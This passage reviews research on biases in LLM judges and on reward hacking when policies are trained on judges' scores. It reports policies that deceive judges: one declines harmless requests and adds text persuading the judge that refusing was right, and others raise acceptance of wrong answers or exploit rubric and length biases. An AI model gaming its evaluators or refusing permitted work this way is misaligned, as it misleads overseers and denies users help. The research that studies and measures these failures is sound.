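In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD), to review a judge's verdicts for length, position, bandwagon and sentiment bias. Sentiment bias is a preference for answers with a cheerful tone.

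To create training data, the researchers had judges answer ordinary questions and then the same questions with a cue added. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the altered one. A reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict and predicted whether it was biased. The researchers kept about 1,670 analyses whose predictions matched the labels and used them to fine-tune models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs.

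In use, the detector and the judge work in a loop:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis ending in "yes" or "no" for bias.
3. If the detector finds no bias, the verdict stands.
4. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and gives a new verdict.
5. The detector reviews the new verdict, and the loop continues until it finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

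Yang and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version, RBD-8B, raised accuracy by 18.5 points and consistency by 10.9 points on average across eight judges. They count a verdict as consistent only if it is right both before and after the change, which is stricter than the usual definition.

| Bias | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37.2 points | 26.2 points |
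| Bandwagon | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Sentiment | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Position | Not included | 7.2 |

Much of the average gain comes from the length test, which was unusual. Its questions were school mathematics problems in which the right option was only a final answer, about two tokens long, and the wrong option was a full solution averaging 139 tokens. A detector could therefore correct the judge by solving the problem, without recognizing length bias. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it was given only the detector's yes or no, and to 91.2% when it was given the full analysis.

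RBD-8B helped much less on existing benchmarks. Averaged over the eight judges, it improved results on LLMBar and JudgeBench by 1.0 to 2.1 points for length and bandwagon bias. The 14-billion-parameter version improved them by 4.6 to 11.1 points on the same tests.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the detector had merely learned to distrust long or popular answers. They built one test where the longer answer was always right and another where the majority was always right. A detector trained on labels without analyses failed on most of these examples, and its accuracy on the length test fell to zero. The detector trained on analyses still did well. This is good evidence that learning from reasoning can prevent this kind of shortcut.

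### When the judge reviews itself

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer judges still need a separate detector. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B with their default reasoning settings. In one condition, the prompt warned the judge about the bias being tested. In another, the judge gave a verdict, reviewed it for that bias and decided again. In a third, RBD-8B did the review instead.

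The table averages the three judges' results. The position row shows consistency, and the other rows show accuracy with the cue present.

| Bias | No remedy | Named warning | Self-review | RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 72.9% |
| Bandwagon | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
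| Sentiment | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Self-review did better on average than the trained detector, RBD-8B, for every bias. It improved 20 of the 21 individual results, all except gpt-oss-120b's position consistency. RBD-8B lowered position consistency for all three judges, and Gemma's fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The detector receives the answers in only one order, so it has no direct evidence of position bias. It may also be too weak to review these judges, though Yang and colleagues found small gains in consistency with older judges.

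For authority bias, a warning beforehand worked better than a review afterwards. Of 106 cases that Claude had got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-review only 28. In its reviews, Claude typically noted that the citation was invented and the claim was false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Naming the bias also helped for some biases. Yin and colleagues had Claude review its verdict either for a named bias or for "any systematic bias". On length, the general review raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the review named length. On position and sentiment, the general review did slightly better than the named one. A general review may therefore help most when the judge can work out which bias to look for.

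As in JudgeBiasBench, the cues always favoured a wrong answer, except in the position test, so these results don't show how much a judge overcorrects. Yin and colleagues also didn't test a second attempt with no mention of bias, so some of the benefit of self-review may come simply from reconsidering the answers.

### Judging both orders

Judging a pair in both orders deals with position bias without any reasoning. If the judge scores each answer, a developer can average the two scores that each answer receives. Let *c* be how much better the first answer really is than the second, in the judge's view, and *b* the advantage the judge gives to whichever answer comes first:

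average difference = [(*c* + *b*) + (*c* − *b*)] ÷ 2 = *c*

Suppose a judge would give two answers 7 and 7.5, but adds a point to whichever it reads first. It scores them 8 and 7.5 in one order, and 7 and 8.5 in the other. The averages across the two orders are 7.5 and 8, so the better answer scores higher by the correct half point.

The bias *b* can differ from question to question, but averaging removes it completely only if it is equally strong in both orders of the same pair. Its strength could differ between the orders if reading a flawed answer first changes how the judge reads the sound one, as *Tampered ML* suggested.

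If the judge gives only a choice, developers can use Zheng and colleagues' rule, which records a tie when the verdicts from the two orders differ. For a judge that doesn't vary between runs, this rule makes the result independent of order, which none of the reasoning remedies can guarantee. Reasoning can still reduce the number of ties by making reversals rarer, as thinking did for Qwen3-4B on programming and mathematics.

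*Judging the Judges* tested both approaches on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, and combining the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 7.5. For Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning alone raised agreement by 7.3 points, and the combination raised it by 11.5.

Flash may have matched the human labels more often with swapping because swapping produces more ties, and those labels include ties. Less position bias probably doesn't explain the gain, since all five judges in the study had a position preference of 4 points or less when the two answers were identical.

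Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a bias toward formatting, because formatting, like length, stays with the answer. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, by 40 to 76 points. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

The remedies also differ in cost:

| Method | Cost |
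|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 1.82 times the computation of a direct verdict for Qwen3-4B |
| Hand-written plan | Time to write it, then a longer prompt |
| Plan written by the judge | One extra call per question |
| Warning or general self-reflection | A few more lines in the prompt |
| Worked examples | A much longer prompt (seven examples took 8.16 times the computation for Qwen3-4B) |
| Self-review | A written review and a second verdict |
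| RBD-8B | About 470 tokens, 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per review, plus any new verdicts |
| Both orders | Two verdicts instead of one |

A plan written from the question alone can be reused for both answer orders and any number of answers, which reduces the computation per comparison. Self-review must be repeated for every verdict, so using it in both orders takes about six steps instead of one. Rewarding a judge for order consistency during training, as in J1, moves some of the computation from judging to training. Combining order swapping, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning can still be inexpensive with a cheap judge. With this combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them 69.5% of the time at about 1.5 cents.

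## Whether lower bias on tests holds up when a model is trained on the judge's scores

A judge that does well on bias tests could still be a poor source of rewards. The tests use a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change as the policy learns what the judge rewards. If the judge overrates some feature of an answer, the policy may produce that feature by chance and then repeat it, even if no test covered that flaw in the judge.

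### Which flaws a policy finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on mathematics problems with seven judges that compared its answers with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept a meaningless string, such as a single opening bracket, as correct. Training can reinforce the string only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so the researchers calculated

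exposure = responses per training step × share that consist of the string × chance that the judge accepts it

Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per step. If one string makes up 3% of them and the judge wrongly rewards it 60% of the time, it gets about 4.6 rewards per step. If another makes up 0.3% and the judge wrongly rewards it 90% of the time, it gets about 0.7. The rarer string would look like the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone, but the policy would probably exploit the more common one first.

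Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The first string they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was based on, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. The judge accepted the bracket on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%.

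Lyu and colleagues had added these strings to the policy's earlier training data because the policy almost never wrote them otherwise. Their results therefore predict which flaw a policy exploits first, but not how often policies exploit flaws in ordinary training.

### Liu and colleagues' experiment

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges as sources of rewards. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores they treated as correct. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples.

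The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these scores to act as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to write only a score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces and scores, then trained with GRPO to match its scores more closely. The researchers then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

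Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement scores are multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Without fine-tuning, the Qwen3 models generally agreed more with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned before scoring. The exception was the 1.7B model, which often skipped its reasoning trace.

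Fine-tuning made the difference much smaller. The 14B non-reasoning judge rose from 41.7 to 87.8, which put it between the 4B reasoning judge at 85.9 and the 8B reasoning judge at 89.3. On these figures alone, a developer might well choose the non-reasoning judge, because it doesn't write a long reasoning trace for every answer.

### Scores during training

The judges produced very different results in training. Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell. This is reward hacking, in which a policy's reward goes up without the improvement it is meant to measure. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall. Penalising the policy for drifting too far from its starting model, a common safeguard, didn't prevent it either.

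Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got almost the top score from their own judge, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for them kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Its scores for policies trained on the 1.7B reasoning judge eventually declined, though less than for those trained on the 1.7B non-reasoning judge.

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b as well, so these scores don't show that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. The policy declined harmless requests and added text meant to persuade the judge that refusing was the right response. It did so consistently in more than 100 outputs that they inspected.

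The judges' prompt already included a warning about answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers tried several stronger versions of the prompt with gpt-oss-120b, but it still failed to detect the deception. The outputs they describe come from late in training, so some of the slower improvement before step 700 may have been genuine.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. On creative writing it scored 89.6%, close to o3's 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics. The researchers think the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did worse because of their different starting models.

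### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues changed the judges' training in several ways to find out why policies trained with the reasoning judges got such high gold-standard scores. For each judge, the table shows how well it agreed with gpt-oss-120b before policy training and how gpt-oss-120b later scored the policies trained with it.

| Judge | Reasons first | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
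|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, fine-tuned on scores | No | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, also given gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | No | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Yes | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Yes | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

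The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the one trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's traces produced policies with high gold-standard scores. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies also failed to reach high gold-standard scores. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was evidently a poor predictor of how these judges would score the unusual answers that the policies learned to write.

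The judges trained only by reinforcement learning also wrote a trace before each score, so writing a trace wasn't enough to produce the advantage. A Qwen3-4B reasoning judge with no fine-tuning produced only limited improvement. The advantage depended on imitating traces from the same model that later graded the policies.

The length of those traces mattered too. The researchers trained 8B judges on traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens on average and had an agreement score of 79.9, compared with 200 tokens and 86.0 for the medium-effort judge and 982 tokens and 89.3 for the high-effort judge. Reward hacking was worst in models trained on the low-effort judge's scores, and models trained on the high-effort judge's scores had the highest average gold-standard scores. The low-effort judge had fewer training examples, 125,000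 compared with about 165,000, which may explain part of its poor result.

In a smaller experiment, the judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. This made training about six times slower, so the researchers used only 8B judges and the Llama policy. After fine-tuning, the reasoning judge picked the same answer as gpt-oss-120b 94.8% of the time, and the non-reasoning judge 90.0%. Again, only the policy trained on the reasoning judge got high gold-standard scores, and it also used deception.

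That policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. For hard prompts, the judge, GPT-4.1, had to write its own answer before judging the others, so a form of solve-then-judge didn't protect it. GPT-4.1 often accepted claims in the policy's outputs about what the task required.

### Whether a shared blind spot is a bias

Policies trained on the reasoning judges' scores wrote answers that the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated highly. If its ratings define what a good answer is, the non-reasoning judges were biased and the reasoning judges were much less so.

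But a verdict should depend on the quality of the answer, and declining a harmless request doesn't help the user. By that standard, the trained judge and gpt-oss-120b share a bias. Comparing their scores can't reveal it, as a simple model shows:

trained judge's score = quality + shared error + its own error

gold-standard score = quality + shared error

The trained judge's score differs from the gold-standard score only by the trained judge's own error. A policy that exploits this error raises its reward without raising its gold-standard score, as happened with the non-reasoning judges. If the trained judge has little error of its own, the policy can raise its reward only by improving quality or by increasing the error both scores share, and either one also raises the gold-standard score.

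Imitating gpt-oss-120b's traces may have had such a large effect because it taught the judges how that model reaches its scores. They may then score unfamiliar answers as gpt-oss-120b would and make the same mistakes. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that reasoning made the judges generally harder to fool, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

The bias tests described earlier would probably have missed this, because they usually add one known cue to an answer that still attempts the task. These outputs combined several kinds of persuasion and didn't attempt the task.

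### Checking against correct answers

The clearest independent check is to compare the policy's answers with correct answers hidden from both the judge and the policy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with Qwen3-4B, which answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. The setup suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation didn't occur.

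Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 57% after one round. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 76% and 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed, up from 44%. Many of these blind spots existed before training, but the policy learned to exploit them more often.

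Using all three judges as the reward didn't help. The policy learned to satisfy all three at once, and a larger Qwen judge that wasn't part of the reward accepted 85% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 56%.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. On a set of 128 questions, a judge prompted to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but one that had to write down its own answer before comparing accepted 1.2%. As a training reward, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

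These results are better than those of GPT-4 in 2023, which often copied the candidates' mistakes when it solved problems in the same prompt. But Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems, and the answer to each was a single number. On programming tasks, committing to its own solution first made the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Requests like those in Liu and colleagues' experiment often have no single answer for a judge to commit to.

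A better judge can limit how much a policy learns to exploit it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on mathematics problems with judges that gave a direct yes or no. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With Qwen2.5-7B, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

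Across Wang's 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers later. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, whose judges had reference answers and were all at least 93% accurate on ordinary responses, so accuracy was little help in predicting which ones would accept a strange string. Wang's judges had no references and differed much more in how well they recognised plausible mistakes.

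Larger models show the same pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on a weaker judge's scores, using correct answers only for evaluation. The policy's reward rose while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. It also raised the policy's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from correct answers.

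The critic also exploited the judge's length bias. In early experiments without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by making its critiques much longer. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words.

### When there are no correct answers

For open-ended tasks, researchers often use judges from several companies as an independent check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. A judge rewarded each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later checked the judge's decisions. The researchers measured how often all three panel members found a criterion unmet when the training judge had marked it as newly met.

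With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b, but this result shows that using it as a judge doesn't always lead to such severe exploitation. The two studies used different policies, tasks and scoring methods, and specific criteria may leave less room for deception than a single overall score.

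The criteria can also be the problem. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, judges that used the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges that assessed overall quality without them preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less concise, relevant and factually accurate. Huang and colleagues similarly attributed reasoning judges' preference for padded answers to the credit such answers can earn on many separate criteria.

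Another check is to plant a known bias in the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a bonus for features such as praising its own answer, and separately recorded its score without the bonus. On a test of following instructions, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM is the judge, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the decline in instruction following.

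### What human graders could add

Liu and colleagues found the deception by reading the outputs, but they didn't have people score the policies. Human scores would show how much each policy actually improved or got worse, and whether the policies trained on reasoning judges were ever better for users. Graders shouldn't know which judge trained the policy, and they should see outputs from several points in training, because a policy might improve for several hundred steps before it learns to deceive the judge.

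*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports a small comparison between human experts and LLM judges for a different policy, which was trained on an LLM judge's scores to replicate research. The experts ranked some of the policy's attempts, and their rankings agreed only weakly with those of the judge that used a rubric (0.19) and a baseline judge (0.15). The researchers chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher.

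People wouldn't need expertise to notice that a policy had declined a harmless request. Subtler exploitation, such as a medical answer that gets full credit for satisfying only half of a criterion, is harder to spot. Several graders with the relevant expertise would have to assess each answer. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel members with human graders, the judges agreed with the graders about as well as human graders in other studies had agreed with each other.
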